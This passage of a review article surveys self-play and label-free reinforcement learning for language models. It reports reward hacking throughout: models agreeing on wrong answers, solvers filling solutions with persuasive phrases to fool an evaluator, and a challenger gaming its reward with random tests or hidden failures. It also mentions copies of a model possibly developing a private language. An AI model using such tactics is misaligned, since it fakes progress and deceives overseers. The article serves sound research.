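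Self-play also helped outside games, where a version trained on three games raised a debate system's average score on mathematics and general-knowledge tests from 72.5 to 76.0 per cent. These players learned a policy and had no value head, so the experiment is evidence about the choice of opponent but doesn't test the accuracy of a judge.

### Rewarding agreement

When the correct answers aren't known, researchers often reward a model for agreeing with itself instead. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a mathematics model write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

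At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on separate competition problems. With two of the three sets of training problems, it did about as well as training with the correct answers. With the largest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the score the model gave itself jumped. By then its solutions ended in nearly the same final answer whatever the question. A small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop training.

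*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of this failure. A model asked how much sugar a solution needs correctly worked out 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because its other attempts also answered 0. Rewarding agreement makes training a coordination problem, like the game in which two players have to pull the same lever, because any answer earns the full reward if every attempt gives it.

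He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why voting strengthens whatever the model already prefers. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. If training fully adapts the model to one round of votes, this probability becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 64, 83 and 93 per cent in three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each step, but in the same direction. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so a wrong favourite grows just as fast as a right one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

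He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. On the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

The next experiment compared five rewards based on votes or confidence, each with its own tuned settings. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

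However, a wrong vote is not always harmful. When He and colleagues trained the model on single problems where it mostly favoured a wrong answer, it learned to solve two other problems it had got wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that voting stayed stable when the votes on a question came from answers to a rephrased version of it. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without known answers works.

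### Learning to convince a checker

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) replaced the vote with an evaluator's judgment. A model solved school mathematics problems, and an evaluator then received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigned to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model itself.

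Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, almost exactly as it did with known answers. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions were full of stock phrases claiming that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated it over and over.

The solver had become something like the adversary programs in Go. At first the evaluator's judgments were good enough to teach the model mathematics, so the evaluator's errors on ordinary solutions cannot have mattered much. The errors became common because the solver learned to produce the solutions that caused them. Freezing the evaluator is not a reliable fix, since accuracy also began to fall with two of the frozen evaluators the researchers tried.

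Using several evaluators did not prevent the collapse either. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the model and three other frozen models, but the solver, which trained against all four at once, found wrong solutions that most of them accepted. In Go, an attack on KataGo worked only occasionally against other programs, but the adversary had not trained against those programs.

A small amount of outside information helped much more. When the evaluator saw the correct answer to 10 per cent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1 per cent it dropped only slightly. So few may have been enough partly because the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". A probability of 0.99 gives a reward of −0.01, while a probability of 0.0001 gives −9.2. A wrong answer to one of the checked problems can therefore lower the reward far more than a persuasive phrase raises it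 on other problems.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent's actions. The model could raise its score by adding praise for its own predictions. Its developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise could not influence.

### Checking the tasks as well as the answers

A challenger adds another risk because it also controls what the solver practises. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a model that wrote short Python programs and then predicted their output. In some runs, a filter executed each program twice and added it to the training data only if it ran without failing and gave the same output both times. The table shows the share of correct predictions on test problems, which was about 0.14 before training.

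| Reward for the solver | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the true output | 0.71 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Agreeing with its other predictions | 0.67 | 0.002 to 0.007 |

With the filter, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding the truth. Without it, even rewarding the truth was not enough, because the challenger wrote programs whose output was ambiguous or changed from run to run. In a simpler programming language where every program has exactly one output, a solver trained without the filter stayed near its starting level when rewarded for the truth but still got worse when rewarded for agreement.

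Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the tasks matters more than improving the reward. However, the agreement reward's success may not last, since their runs had at most 700 steps. The most stable runs in He and colleagues' study also looked healthy at 700 steps.

When a filter let through 40 per cent of the programs it should have rejected, accuracy on predicting outputs fell to 0.004. This damage was easy to miss because the average over a wider mix of tests was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

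### A challenger that teaches nothing

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model insert bugs into real software and then repair them. The software's tests served as the outside check. The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on one benchmark of real software problems and by 7.8 on another. It did better than a version trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

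In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that this progress would stop if the challenger became clever enough. In Go, a player gains only at the opponent's expense, so each side has a reason to improve, but a challenger can earn its best possible reward without teaching the solver anything.

In their system, the solver tries to repair each bug several times, typically eight. If a share $s$ of the attempts succeeds, the challenger's reward is $1-1.8s$, except that it is −0.8 when every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the challenger's expected reward with eight attempts is

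$$R(p)=1-1.8\,p-1.8\,(1-p)^8$$

This is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, so the challenger does best if roughly a quarter of the attempts succeed. It could arrange this in several ways:

- It could write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does.
- If the rules require tests to give repeatable results, it could calculate the "random" result from the text of the solver's code.
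- If it cannot change the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program and make the code too obscure for the solver to find it.
- It could keep to one kind of task and adjust the difficulty, for example by setting longer and longer multiplications.

This argument is theoretical, and the experiments did not produce a challenger that used random tests. However, when the instructions simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Instructions to remove larger pieces of code worked better. The model also improved almost as much when the challenger's reward ignored the solver's success rate, which suggests that the challenger had learned little about controlling the difficulty.

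Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed something closer to the predicted behaviour in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Their challenger wrote theorems to help a solver with a fixed set of about 3,300 problems. Lean checked that each proof was valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. In long runs, the challenger drifted towards needlessly complicated theorems. More than 80 per cent of them had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with less than 10 per cent of the original problems. The solver proved many of these theorems but learned little that helped with the original problems.

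Bailey and colleagues reduced the drift by having a frozen copy of the starting model score each new theorem for relevance and clarity. This raised the estimated long-run share of solved problems from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent. The gain is small, only slightly above the 1.1 points below which they treat differences with caution. But it shows that a model's own judgement can help when something else decides whether the answers are correct. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters eventually solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion did in four attempts at each problem.

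Training can also keep producing gains for more than a few rounds without a program or proof checker. *SPADE* notes that R-Zero, a challenger-solver method that relies on the model's agreement with itself, stopped improving after a few rounds. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that learns from pairs of answers instead of its own scores. It assumes that the solver's answer is better than the challenger's, and that an answer built up from smaller parts is better than one written in a single attempt. The method kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with got worse after two. On tasks with no automatic check, it beat them by an average of 8.0 points. This is the best evidence here that a judge can keep improving without known answers, although the judge would learn a systematic error if either assumption were wrong for some kind of task.

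### How far the comparison holds

Language models have shown a version of one failure from games, in which the score used in training rises while real performance does not. KataGo's weakness with rings hardly showed in ordinary games, but the language models that learned from their own votes or verdicts became worse at ordinary questions, a decline that a short test with known answers reveals.

A hidden weakness in an otherwise good judge would be closer to KataGo's case, and the frozen evaluators that began to mislead the solver are one example. The evidence on whether repairs to such a judge would last comes mainly from Go, where newly trained adversaries beat every defended program that researchers tested. None of these language-model experiments froze a repaired judge and then trained a new solver to exploit it.

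The idea that copies of a language model will develop a private language also rests partly on analogy. Wei and colleagues expect this to happen if self-play continues for long without human text, and cite small communication games in which it did. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) mentions a related observation, that language models' long conversations with themselves drift towards the same few states whatever the topic.

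Most of the experiments used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the software agent had 32 billion, so larger models may behave differently. The clearest failures come from mathematics, science and code, where researchers knew the correct answers and could see accuracy fall as the score rose. Essays and advice often have no agreed measure of accuracy, so a rising score could mean that the writing has improved or only that the model has learned what its judge scores highly.
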